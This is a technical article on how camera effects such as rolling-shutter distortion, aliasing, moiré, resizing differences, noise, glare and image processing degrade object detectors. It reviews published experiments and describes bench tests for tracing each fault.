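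The distortion can look dramatic in close-ups. Axis' *Global shutter vs rolling shutter* (2026), a white paper from a maker of security cameras, considers a car that passes side-on and fills the height of a 1,080-row picture. With a row time of 10 microseconds, the car leans by 64 pixels at 30 km/h and by 213 pixels, or 11 degrees, at 100 km/h. But even at 100 km/h the car travels only 30 centimetres during the readout, about 7% of the length of a 4.5-metre car.

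An object moving down the picture, in the direction of the readout, appears stretched, and one moving up appears squashed. With the example camera, an object 400 rows tall moving at 1,000 pixels a second gains or loses about 6 rows. Traffic coming towards a camera is distorted less because it moves slowly through the image. Axis calculates that a car travelling at 100 km/h, 30 metres from a camera mounted 6 metres above the road, changes height by about 3 pixels.

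Fast rotation causes much more distortion. Axis calculates that the blades of a fan that fills the picture stretch by more than 1% at speeds above only 0.3 revolutions a second. Its photographs show a golf club that looks bent and propeller blades whose true shape is hard to guess. In cases like these, the distortion may prevent recognition altogether, an effect that the size of the lean does not measure. A longer exposure only hides the distortion behind blur.

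A faster sensor reduces the distortion in proportion to its row time. *Rolling shutter sensors*, a page from the camera maker IDS Imaging, gives a readout time of 50 milliseconds for older 5-megapixel sensors and about 4 milliseconds for recent ones. An object that fills the height of the picture and moves sideways at 1,000 pixels a second would lean by 50 pixels on the old sensor and about 4 on the new one.

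### What the lean does to a box

If a predicted box has the right size but sits too far to one side,

IoU = (width − offset) / (width + offset).

For a box 100 pixels wide, an offset of 6 pixels gives an intersection over union of 94/106 = 0.89, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.9. An offset of 60 pixels gives 40/160 = 0.25 and fails both. The box fails at 0.5 only if the offset exceeds a third of its width. An object 400 rows tall would lean by 33 pixels only if it moved at about 5,600 pixels a second, fast enough to cross the whole picture in a third of a second.

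A lean of 6 pixels is usually less harmful than an offset of 6 pixels. A tight box around the leaning object is 106 pixels wide, and its IoU with the upright 100-pixel box inside it is 0.94. An offset arises when the reference position was measured at a different moment from when the camera recorded the object. For example, a laser scanner might give an object's position at the instant the frame begins. If the object is 400 rows down the picture, the example camera records it 6 milliseconds later, and an object moving at 1,000 pixels a second has moved 6 pixels by then. At the bottom of the picture, the offset is 16 pixels.

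Test results therefore depend on the source of the true boxes. If a person draws them on the rolling-shutter image, they include the lean and the offset, and reproducing both does not lower the detector's score. The detector could then score well and still give positions that differ from the laser scanner's measurements.

Speeds computed from boxes have a related error. Shrbený and colleagues worked it out for meteors. If an object moves down by a given share of the picture's height between two frames, and the software takes the frame interval as the time between them, it overestimates the speed by

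share of height moved × (readout time / frame interval).

On the example camera, an object that moves down 100 rows between frames appears to move 4.5% faster than it does. An object moving horizontally stays in the same rows, so its measured speed is correct.

### When the camera moves

A moving camera distorts stationary objects too. Meingast, Geyer and Sastry showed in *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* that for motion parallel to the sensor, each point's displacement is proportional to its speed through the image and shrinks towards zero as the readout gets faster. They suggest ignoring displacements of less than a pixel, since locating a feature in an image has an error of about that size anyway. For an object that spans all 1,080 rows of the example camera, the displacement stays below a pixel at speeds under 62 pixels a second.

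How the camera moves determines which objects lean. When it moves sideways, near objects lean more than distant ones, but when it turns, distance makes no difference. If a car turns a corner at 30 degrees a second, the image from its camera moves at about 870 pixels a second, which makes every building near the middle of the picture lean by three quarters of a degree. When the camera moves straight ahead, according to Kim and colleagues' equations, objects in the middle do not lean, and other objects lean more the closer they are to the sides. When the camera rolls about its viewing direction, straight lines become curves.

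Vibration bends objects in the image because the camera changes direction during the readout. Defense Advancement, a trade publication, names unbalanced propulsion as a cause of wobbling drone footage, even from cameras on damped mounts. A propeller turning 6,000 times a minute can shake the camera 100 times a second, and on the example camera one cycle of that vibration spans 667 rows. A swing of a tenth of a degree each way shifts the image by 3 pixels each way, so a pole running the height of the picture becomes a wave 6 pixels from side to side. An object 50 rows tall leans by at most 1.4 pixels, but its position shifts by up to 3, and the shift can change from frame to frame. A 3-pixel offset matters little for a box 100 pixels wide, but it reduces the IoU to 0.54 for a distant sign 10 pixels wide.

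### A simulated comparison

To measure how the shutter affects detection, Hu and colleagues built 40 street scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and rendered them at 32,400 frames a second, at five times of day and from five cameras. They used the first of every 1,080 frames as a global-shutter image. They built the matching rolling-shutter image by taking the top row from the first frame, the next row from the second frame, and so on. The row time is therefore 31 microseconds, about twice that of the example camera, and the full readout takes a thirtieth of a second.

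Hu and colleagues used four image sets that differed in shutter and pedestrian speed. Pedestrians moved at up to 2 metres a second in two of the sets and ten times as fast in the other two. Each set had 800 images for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The researchers took YOLOv8 and DETR detectors already trained on COCO, trained them further on each set and tested them on images with the same shutter and speed.

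| Detector and walking speed | mAP@50, global | mAP@50, rolling | mAP@50:95, global | mAP@50:95, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| YOLOv8, ten times normal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR, normal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DETR, ten times normal | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a detector may not need corrected images if rough boxes are enough, but that the distortion makes precise boxes harder to learn. The arithmetic supports the conclusion about rough boxes but does not fit their explanation for the loss of precision. Assuming ordinary human proportions, a pedestrian with an average-sized box in the slow rolling-shutter set would be about 140 rows tall. At 2 metres a second, that pedestrian moves 9 millimetres while the camera reads those rows, and so leans by less than a pixel in the image. At ten times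 the speed, the lean would be about 7 pixels. If leaning caused the loss, the gap between the shutters should widen at the higher speed, but it narrows from 0.16 to 0.13 for YOLOv8 and from 0.12 to 0.05 for DETR.

The labels are a likelier cause. Unreal Engine generated the boxes for the global-shutter images, while Hu and colleagues drew the boxes for the rolling-shutter images by hand. In the slow training sets, the automatic boxes average 10,847 square pixels and the hand-drawn ones 7,725. Leaning would make boxes wider, so it cannot explain why the rolling-shutter boxes are smaller. Hand-drawn boxes also vary in ways a model cannot learn, which would hardly affect mAP@50 but would lower mAP@50:95. Hu and colleagues note that the faster pedestrians are larger in the image, so a label error of a few pixels would lower the score less. That would explain why the gap narrows, though nobody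 has tested it.

Another result suggests that the sets differ in more than the shutter. A YOLOv8 model trained only on COCO scored an mAP@50 of 0.67 on the slow rolling-shutter set and 0.12 on the slow global-shutter set. A rolling shutter is very unlikely to improve detection that much. Labelling may contribute, since hand-drawn boxes may resemble COCO's, which people also drew, but it cannot fully explain the gap, because the same model scored 0.05 on both fast sets.

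The test sets are also small. A hundred images contain roughly 320 pedestrians, so chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points in recall. All 1,000 images in each dataset come from the same 40 scenes, and Hu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test scenes out of training.

They also tested whether a detector should be trained on images from the same kind of shutter as the camera it will work with. They combined the data for slow and fast pedestrians and tested YOLOv8 on rolling-shutter images. Its mAP@50 was 0.63 when trained on global-shutter images and 0.82 when trained on rolling-shutter images. The stricter mAP@50:95 rose from 0.23 to 0.35. The model trained on rolling-shutter images also scored an mAP@50 of 0.80 on a mixture of both kinds of image.

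A gain of 0.19 is large, but the new training set also had hand-drawn labels, like those in the test set, instead of automatic ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the training set itself. Using the simulator to label both sets could have separated them, since it has the position of every pedestrian at the moment each row is captured.

### Real footage and corrected images

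Real footage has not filled this gap. In *Camera Assisted Roadside Monitoring for Invasive Alien Plant Species Using Deep Learning*, Dyrmann, Mortensen and colleagues (2021) photographed plants beside Danish motorways with a sideways-facing camera on a car roof. They calculated that an exposure of 1/1000 of a second would blur the image by more than 20 pixels, which means the roadside was moving across the image at over 20,000 pixels a second. At that speed, with the example camera's row time, upright objects would appear to lean by about 17 degrees.

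They nevertheless chose a 12-megapixel rolling-shutter camera over a 5-megapixel global-shutter one, because they judged from sample images that the extra detail outweighed the distortion. Trees lean in the images, though they say the lean is no greater than that of plants in the wind. Experts labelled the plants in the distorted images, and YOLOv3 was trained on them, so the training images, test images and labels all included the lean. This design is sensible for one camera on one kind of road, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform with a different readout time.

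Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Adaptive Warping for Real-World Rolling Shutter Correction*, used a beam splitter to record rolling-shutter video and an undistorted version simultaneously, in scenes where the cameras and objects were moving. A tester could run one detector on both versions and count the objects it finds in only one. Counting objects would be safer than comparing strict IoU scores, because the correct boxes differ slightly between the two versions.

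Researchers who correct rolling-shutter images usually judge the results by image quality. *Single Image Rolling Shutter Removal with Diffusion Models* (2024) measures how closely the output matches a global-shutter image and how accurately the method estimates each pixel's displacement. *StableMotion* (2025) includes instructions for a reviewer to grade corrected images on qualities such as straight lines and natural appearance. Detection scores before and after correction are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. They would be easy to produce, as research on a similar distortion shows. *MAMAT* (2025) repairs video that wobbles because of turbulent air and tests the result with four ready-made detectors. With the best of them, average precision at IoU 0.5 to 0.95 was 66% higher than on the unrepaired video.

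That gain may not carry over to rolling shutters, because turbulence blurs fine detail as well as displacing it. *GaVS* (2025) uses a phone's gyroscope and lens-stabiliser readings to realign blocks of rows, which can undo the camera's rotation but cannot straighten a car that was itself moving. Methods that estimate motion from the images can handle moving objects, but *Towards Nonlinear-Motion-Aware and Occlusion-Robust Rolling Shutter Correction* (2023) found that many go wrong when speed changes during the readout or when one object passes in front of another. *Rolling Shutter Correction with Intermediate Distortion Flow Estimation* (2024) reports that a common way of moving pixels to their corrected places often leaves artefacts. Artefacts on an object's outline, where the detector has to place its box, could do more harm than a lean of two or three pixels.

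## Finding aliasing in the sensor, in resizing and in the network

Aliasing depends on how far apart the samples are across the picture, so it can spoil a photograph of a motionless object in steady light. Bands and leaning objects, by contrast, arise because a camera reads its rows at different times. (A rapidly flickering lamp that appears to blink slowly on video is an example of aliasing in time.) Aliasing can enter in the sensor, when software resizes the image, or inside the network. The remedies differ, so it helps to find the source before trying to fix it.

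### The sampling theorem

According to the sampling theorem, a row of samples can record a regular pattern only if it has more than two samples per repeat. If the pattern is finer, the samples fit a coarser pattern equally well, which appears in the picture instead.

Suppose stripes repeat every 3 pixels, with one dark pixel (0) followed by two light ones (1):

0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1

A program halves the width of the picture by keeping every second pixel:

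0 1 1 0 1 1

The stripes are still 3 pixels apart, although everything else in the picture has shrunk by half. They should be 1.5 pixels apart. Stripes 6 pixels apart in the original (0 0 1 1 1 1) would have given the same result, so no later processing can determine from these pixels which pattern was there.

In general, if stripes are p pixels apart and the program keeps one pixel in every s, the false stripes are

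1 / |s/p − nearest whole number|

new pixels apart. For p = 3 and s = 2 this gives 3. For stripes 2.1 pixels apart it gives 21, so a slight mismatch between pattern and grid can produce very broad bands. Sharp edges also contain fine detail, which is why aliasing can affect objects without any stripes.

The standard remedy is to smooth the picture before discarding pixels. If the program replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the whole row becomes 0.67, a plain grey. This removes the stripes, which are too fine for the smaller picture to show.

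### Moiré from the sensor

The false patterns in photographs of cloth, fences and screens are called moiré. Red and blue pixels each occupy only every second column of the sensor, so they record upright stripes correctly only if the stripes are more than 4 pixels apart. Green pixels occur in every column, so their limit is 2 pixels. If black and white stripes are 3 pixels apart, the green samples record them correctly, but the red and blue samples show stripes 6 pixels apart, as in the worked example. This can produce coloured bands on a grey shirt. The bands vary between cameras because some demosaicing software uses the green samples to correct the other colours, and some cameras have a slightly blurring filter in front of the sensor.

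The distance at which a pattern can begin to cause moiré depends on the camera's resolution and angle of view. In the example camera's image, which is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, fence bars 10 centimetres apart appear 166/d pixels apart, where d is their distance in metres. The spacing falls to 4 pixels at 42 metres, where coloured moiré can begin, and to 2 pixels at 83 metres, where all colours can alias. Thin bars can cause moiré at shorter distances because they contain detail finer than their spacing. At long distances, the lens may prevent moiré by blurring the bars together.

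Screens are particularly troublesome because they have their own pixel grid. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the moiré pattern can change dramatically when the camera moves relative to the screen. In factories that inspect displays, moiré can hide dead pixels and faulty lines. According to *Moiré Zero* (2025), factories usually set the camera slightly out of focus, which suppresses the moiré but also blurs the defects.

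There is less evidence on how moiré affects recognition. *Exploring the Impact of Moire Pattern on Deepfake Detectors* (2024) warns that moiré often causes misclassification when people film a screen with a phone. In *Through the Lens* (2025), Tariq, Heo and colleagues built a benchmark of such recordings for deepfake detectors. These programs are a poor guide to how a car detector would behave, since they may rely on faint traces that moiré easily covers. Filming a screen also changes brightness, colour and sharpness, so moiré may not cause all of the errors.

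### Two resizing routines, two different pictures

If a detector needs an image 640 pixels wide, software has to shrink the example camera's picture to a third of its width. A good routine averages over a wider area the more it shrinks the picture. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python library PIL did this, but OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default.

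When shrinking an image by a factor of exactly three, a bilinear routine that doesn't widen its average usually copies one pixel in nine and ignores the other eight. An upright pole one pixel wide then has a one in three chance of appearing at full contrast, and otherwise vanishes. A routine that does widen its average always keeps a third of the pole's contrast, sometimes divided between two pixels.

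If researchers train a model in Python with PIL and engineers rewrite the resizing step with OpenCV for the finished product, the model can receive different images from the same photograph. Parmar and colleagues measured such differences by shrinking one set of face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several routines. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features computed by a standard classifier and is 0 for identical sets. PIL's bilinear and bicubic routines, which both smooth the image, were 0.64 apart, but the PyTorch and TensorFlow routines were about 4.3 from PIL's bicubic. Replacing the real faces with computer-generated ones made a smaller difference than switching to PyTorch or TensorFlow, with a distance of 2.98 when both sets went through PIL's bicubic routine.

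The distance does not measure how many objects a detector would miss, and a model trained on aliased images may perform well on them. Using the same resizing routine in training and deployment is therefore probably more important than using the best one. Library defaults can change between versions, so comparing the resized images is safer than trusting the documentation.

### How a network loses samples

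A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and calculates a response at each position. To save computation, it discards most of these responses over successive layers. A convolution with a stride of 2 calculates a response only at every second position, and max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small block.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with a row of eight responses:

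0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Keeping the larger value in each pair gives 0 1 0 1. If the image moves by one pixel, the pairs change and the result is 1 1 1 1, which no longer shows the pattern.

When an image is shifted, the network's output is certain to stay the same only if the shift in each direction is a multiple of the total factor by which the network reduces the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives the example of a network that reduces the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the output unchanged.

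They also moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the classifier's top label changed. For crops like those used in training, the label changed in 5 to 14% of cases across the five networks they list figures for. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, it changed in 11 to 29%.

All the networks had been trained on randomly shifted crops, but this did not fully prevent the label changes. Azulay and Weiss found that labels rarely changed for images that closely resembled the training images, but changed almost 30% of the time for the least similar ones. They attribute this to photographers' habits, such as taking close-ups of dogs with the face in the centre. A fixed wall-mounted camera takes few such pictures, so a model may be less stable on its images than on the original test set.

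Small image shifts also change the output of detectors. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each COCO validation image on a black background at four positions, no more than one pixel apart in either direction. They then searched for the positions that gave the highest score over the whole set and those that gave the lowest. Faster R-CNN had an mAP@50 of 0.590 on the unshifted images, 0.557 with the worst positions and 0.621 with the best. The gap between best and worst was 0.064, compared with 0.051 for RetinaNet and 0.081 for CenterNet. In one image, a tiny shift changed the predicted label of an elephant to "cow".

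A random one-pixel shift would lower the average score by much less than 0.064, because gains on some images offset losses on others. Individual detections still come and go, which the average score does not show. In video from a slightly vibrating camera, a box could flicker for this reason alone. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, the gap for RetinaNet grew to 0.215 on a sample of 100 images. That figure exaggerates the effect of distance, because picking the best and worst of 256 positions would widen the gap even if longer shifts did no more harm than short ones.

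### Smoothing inside the network

Zhang separated max pooling into two operations and put smoothing between them. For the row above, treated as if its ends were joined, the steps are:

1. Take the larger of each value and the next, at every position: 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1.
2. Average each value with its neighbours, giving the middle one double weight: 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75.
3. Keep every second value: 0.5 1 0.5 1, or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 if the image has moved by one pixel.

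The two results still differ, but by at most 0.25 instead of 1. For a strided convolution, the network calculates the response at every position, smooths the responses, and then discards half of them in each direction.

Wider filters suppress more aliasing but also remove detail that the smaller grid could have kept. The table gives the calculated contrast left after filtering in stripes 3 pixels apart, which would alias when the network keeps every second value, and in stripes 6 pixels apart, which would not. It also gives Zhang's results for the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where consistency is the share of images that the classifier labels the same at two random shifts.

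| Filter weights | 3-pixel stripes left | 6-pixel stripes left | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 87% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 25% | 75% | 76.8% | 90.9% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 6% | 56% | 77.0% | 91.3% |

Accuracy rose despite the lost detail, which surprised Zhang. In a smaller network, the widest filter he tried added 12.3% to the running time. To limit the extra running time, he did not smooth the first strided convolution in ResNet-50, so aliasing can still enter where the image is most detailed.

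Smoothing helps detectors too, though less reliably. When Manfredi and Wang retrained Faster R-CNN with it, the gap in mAP@50 fell from 0.064 to 0.046 and the ordinary score barely changed. RetinaNet's gap in mAP@50:95 fell from 0.022 to 0.014, but its ordinary score also fell, from 0.365 to 0.352. Their mAP@50 figures for the smoothed RetinaNet are inconsistent, because the best and worst scores differ by 0.072 but the reported gap is 0.034. Running a detector on all four shifted copies and merging the boxes raised mAP@50:95 by 0.002 to 0.010, at four times the computation.

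Smoothing does not fully solve the problem because networks also contain thresholds. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which smoothing and sampling produce 0 4 4 0 for one position of an object and 1 6 1 0 for the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next stage sets every value below 5 to zero, the first total becomes 0 and the second becomes 6. When Azulay and Weiss tested smoothed networks on shrunken images against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

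### Vision transformers and newer models

Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out that this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. They describe transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than ordinary convolutional networks. A single filter strong enough to prevent aliasing at such a large stride would remove too much detail, so they reduced the image in several smaller steps, smoothing at each one. They also changed other parts of the network that respond to shifts.

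A modified version of the classifier XCiT-Small kept the same label after a random shift 99.5% of the time, up from 91.4% for the original, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. When an image counted as correct only if the label was right at all 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels, the score rose from 70.9% to 81.3%. Training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less computation. Its method chooses which samples to keep based on the image's content, so the choice moves with the object. When Michaeli and Soudry applied the method to XCiT-Small, every predicted label stayed the same under whole-pixel shifts, but only 94.0% did under half-pixel shifts, which matters because real cameras do not move in whole pixels.

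Most of these figures come from cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed out on one side return on the other. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) instead moved a window across a larger picture, which is closer to what happens when a camera turns slightly. After a random one-pixel shift, the predicted label stayed the same for 97.6% of images with DINOv2 and 94.4% with OpenCLIP, two models trained on very large image collections.

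The internal representations were less stable. Shifman and Weiss used them to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and the worst one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The test is severe, because many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar. Still, other systems build on these representations, so the instability could affect tasks that need finer distinctions than the class label. Choosing the crop by a fixed rule, so that a shifted picture usually yields the same crop, reduced DINOv2's 38% to about 5% but also lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. This method suits a classifier better than a detector, which has to search the whole picture.

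*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) leaves the model unchanged. Its method runs the model with the patch grid in several positions, then realigns and averages the outputs, so the computation grows with the number of positions.

None of these results for transformers measures how stable a current detector's boxes are. Manfredi and Wang tested three detectors, all from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones could be more or less stable. Anyone deploying a newer detector can measure its stability directly with a shift test.

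### Whether smoothing helps with real moiré

A network that is stable under shifts may still fail on moiré. Once the sensor turns stripes 3 pixels apart into stripes 6 pixels apart, the false stripes are as coarse as many genuine features. The strongest filter in the table above leaves 56% of their contrast. Smoothing during resizing or in the network can prevent new aliasing at those stages, but it cannot restore detail the sensor didn't record. Blurring the light before it reaches the sensor prevents the false stripes, and display inspectors do this by defocusing the camera.

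The published gains do not show whether smoothing the network helps with moiré either. Zhang tested smoothed networks on pictures with noise, blur, weather and compression added by software, and smoothing lowered the average error from 60.6% to 58.1%. The improvement was generally larger for fine-grained faults such as noise and pixelation, but the test did not include moiré. A fair test would compare the smoothed and unsmoothed networks on photographs of the same objects with and without real moiré.

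### Tracing the cause

The first test shifts the input. The tester crops a window from a slightly larger picture and moves it one pixel at a time, so that real scenery enters at the edge. The true boxes have to move too, because Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, found that boxes one pixel out of place lowered a model's mAP by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. The tester should also count the objects gained and lost at the confidence threshold in use, because these changes may hardly affect mAP.

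Varying the size of the shift helps to separate the effects of resizing from those of the network. If software shrinks the picture to exactly a third, moving the original by 3 pixels moves the small picture by one without changing its pixel values, except at the edges. Any change in the detections then comes from the network. Moving the original by 1 or 2 pixels also changes which pixels the resizing routine uses, so resizing may contribute to the change. As a control, the tester can move the small picture by a number of pixels equal to the network's total downsampling factor, often 32. A convolutional detector should then find almost the same objects, apart from those near the edges.

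The next test is to run the same pictures through the training and deployment resizing steps, subtract one result from the other, and run the detector on both sets of resized pictures. File compression has to stay the same throughout. Parmar and colleagues found that saving photographs as JPEG files at PIL's default quality gave a Fréchet distance of about 21 from the uncompressed versions, far more than any of their resizing routines produced.

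To test the sensor, the tester photographs a printed sheet of stripes at several distances. Paper is better than a screen, which adds its own pixel grid and may flicker. For stripes 2 centimetres apart, the example camera should give these results:

| Distance | Stripe spacing in the full picture | Where false stripes can first appear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8.3 pixels | In the network |
| 7 m | 4.8 pixels | In resizing, if it does not smooth |
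| 12 m | 2.8 pixels | In the sensor, in red and blue |
| 20 m | 1.7 pixels | In the sensor, in all colours |

The tester should view the pictures at full size, since a viewer that shrinks them may add aliasing of its own, and count the stripes. If the sheet has 20 stripes and the picture shows 9, the pattern is false. The combined results point to a cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The full picture has false stripes, which disappear when the lens is slightly out of focus | Sensor |
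| The full picture is correct but the resized one has false stripes | Resizing without enough smoothing |
| Detections improve when the training version of the resizing step replaces the deployed one | Resizing mismatch |
| Detections change when the resized picture moves by 1 pixel but not by 32 | Downsampling in the network |
| Detections change as much at 32 pixels as at 1 | Probably the picture's edges or the object's position |

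The last two rows are less reliable for transformers, because many of them also encode where each patch lies in the picture.

False stripes (moiré) may appear in an image without affecting detection. To check, the tester can photograph a person at the same set of distances in a finely striped shirt and in a plain one of similar brightness. If the detector misses the person in the striped shirt only at distances where false stripes appear, and finds the person in the plain shirt at every distance, moiré is the likely cause.

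## Checking for exposure, noise, glare and processing faults

Most lighting and exposure faults reduce the contrast between an object and its background, whereas aliasing adds false patterns to the image. A tester can estimate the loss of contrast from the amount of light and the exposure time, and use the estimate to predict which objects a detector is likely to miss first.

### Noise in dim light

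Besides photon noise, which grows with the square root of the number of photons, an image contains readout noise. This comes from the electronics that measure each pixel and stays about the same however bright the scene is. If a pixel collects N photons and the readout noise is equivalent to r photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

N / √(N + r²).

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a slightly lighter road at night. A pixel collects 20 photons from the coat or 30 from the road, and r is 5. The difference is 10 photons, and the noise in that difference is

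√(20 + 25 + 30 + 25) = 10 photons.

A pixel of the coat therefore looks much like a pixel of the road. With a hundred times as much light, the difference is 1,000 photons and the noise is only 71, so the coat stands out.

Larger objects are easier to find because averaging n pixels divides the noise by the square root of n. With 4 pixels of coat and 4 of road, the noise falls from 10 photons to 5, and with 400 of each it falls to 0.5. A network combines neighbouring pixels in a similar way, so it may still find a nearby car when it misses a distant pedestrian of the same brightness. Noise removal software also averages pixels, and can smooth away a small object along with the noise.

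Feldman and colleagues filmed a parked car with a phone from 5 metres away as daylight faded to darkness, and the confidence of all four of their detectors stayed high. But at that distance the car filled about 42% of the picture, so the result can't be generalised to small objects.

A tester can check whether noise is hiding a motionless object by averaging 100 frames taken in steady light, which divides the noise by ten and changes little else. If the detector finds the object only in the averaged picture, noise probably caused the misses in single frames.

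### Clipping and motion blur

Clipping can remove contrast. Suppose each pixel can hold 10,000 photons, and a white van would send 12,000 to a pixel while the sky behind it would send 15,000. The camera records 10,000 for both, so the van's outline disappears. Halving the exposure time restores the outline, because the camera then records 6,000 for the van and 7,500 for the sky, but it also halves the light recorded from any dark coat in the same scene.

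Clipping also changes colours. A red traffic light looks white if it is bright enough to saturate the green and blue pixels as well as the red ones. Clipping affects lit signals and pale objects against a bright sky first. A tester can check for it by counting the pixels at the maximum value inside each object's box, preferably in the raw readings, because later processing may move clipped pixels to a slightly lower value.

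In dim light, a longer exposure reduces noise but increases motion blur:

blur = image speed × exposure time.

For the scenes used earlier to calculate the lean from a rolling shutter, the example camera gives these figures:

| Object | Width in the image (pixels) | Blur at 2 ms (pixels) | Blur at 33 ms (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 10 m | 100 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Car at 20 m | 374 | 2.3 | 38 |
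| Cyclist at 5 m | 599 | 4.6 | 76 |
| Signpost at 5 m, filmed from a car | 33 | 18 | 305 |

Blur exceeds lean whenever the exposure lasts longer than the camera takes to read the object's rows, which is about 4 milliseconds for this pedestrian. Night exposures are usually longer than that, so blur is usually the larger problem at night. A 33-millisecond exposure spreads the signpost's 33 pixels over about 305, leaving it with roughly a tenth of its contrast. The cyclist loses sharp edges but keeps most of its shape. Adding light and shortening the exposure in proportion tests for blur without changing the brightness.

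### Flare and ghosts

Flare adds light to parts of the image where the scene is dark. Suppose an oncoming headlamp adds 200 photons to every pixel on and around the pedestrian in the dark coat. The coat now gives 220 photons and the road 230, so the difference is still 10, but the noise has risen from 10 to 22. Software can subtract the extra 200 photons but not the extra noise, so the picture can look repaired while the pedestrian remains hard to detect.

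Flare first affects dark objects near a bright lamp, including the vehicle carrying the lamp. To check for flare, a tester can use a small card to shade the lens from the lamp without shading the scene. If the veil of light or streaks disappear, they came from the lens. If they remain, the light is probably reflecting off something in the scene.

Cameras that merge several exposures clip less, but moving objects can leave ghosts. The distance between an object and its ghost is the object's speed across the image multiplied by the delay between exposures. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the ghost is 2.5 pixels away for the pedestrian and 92 for the signpost, which may appear as two faint posts. Some sensors avoid most of this delay, such as those in the car cameras Kühr and colleagues describe, which have several light-sensitive elements in each pixel instead of merging pictures taken with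 different settings. Pulsed light can disrupt the merging even when nothing moves.

Faults often occur together, and testing them separately can give a wrong estimate of their combined effect. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 sources of disturbance in car cameras and simulates two of them, an obstructed view and distortion by the windscreen. Their combined effect on the detector was not the sum of their separate effects. The same may well be true of darkness and flare, since flare does the most damage when the scene is dim.

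### What the image processor changes

Two image processors can give an object different contrast even when the light and exposure are identical. A common tone curve takes each brightness as a share of the maximum and raises it to the power 1/2.2. In a file with levels from 0 to 255, this puts surfaces at 1% and 2% of the maximum at levels 31 and 43, instead of 3 and 5. The curve reduces the contrast between bright surfaces, so those at 90% and 91% are about one level apart instead of two or three. A different curve can therefore make a dark pedestrian or a pale van fainter than anything in the training images.

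Sharpening increases contrast at edges and can leave a bright or dark outline around an object. Compression discards fine detail, in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels in an ordinary JPEG, and often stores colour at half resolution in each direction. At that resolution, a distant traffic light 4 pixels across has only 2 by 2 colour values. Small objects and objects recognised by colour are most at risk. In their experiment with model cars, Paul and colleagues found that turning off video compression made the object counts steadier, which fits this explanation.

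The best way to isolate the effect of an image processor is to record raw sensor data once, process it with the old and new settings, and run the same detector on both sets of images. Swapping the whole camera also changes the lens and sensor.

Comparing raw images with processed ones takes more work, because a detector trained on processed images has had no training on the darker raw ones. The dark surfaces at levels 31 and 43, for example, would be at 3 and 5 in a raw image, which is nearly black. A fair comparison needs two detectors trained on the same exposures with the same labels, one using the raw versions and the other the processed versions. Raw files may also have been partly processed already. Kühr and colleagues list defect correction, tone mapping and simple noise removal among the steps that can take place on the sensor chip. Raw readings can preserve faint differences that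 later processing would remove, but they cannot recover detail in a van whose pixels the sensor has already clipped.

### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency lights at night can cause flare, clipping and exposure changes together. In their first PaniCar experiment, Feldman and colleagues used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights on its roof. The lights were off for 15 seconds, then on for 15. The researchers ran four COCO-trained detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. Confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but rose and fell repeatedly once they were on, dropping below 0.4 in YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN.

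They repeated the test with blue lights, using seven driver-assistance cameras and a phone. Two of the cameras came from cars that can steer and control their speed, and five were add-on products with functions such as lane or collision warnings. SSD's confidence again fell below 0.4. Even with the lights off, its confidence was steadier with some cameras than with others. The cameras differ in resolution and frame rate, among other things, so the test cannot show how much of the variation came from their image processors.

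The timing is good evidence that the lights caused the drops. A light sensor pointed at the blue lamp recorded a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, and the confidence of all four detectors had a peak at the same frequency. How the light affected the image is less clear. Feldman and colleagues compared two frames and attribute the drops to flare that changes the car's colours. But clipping, automatic exposure and coloured light falling on the car would also change its colours, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

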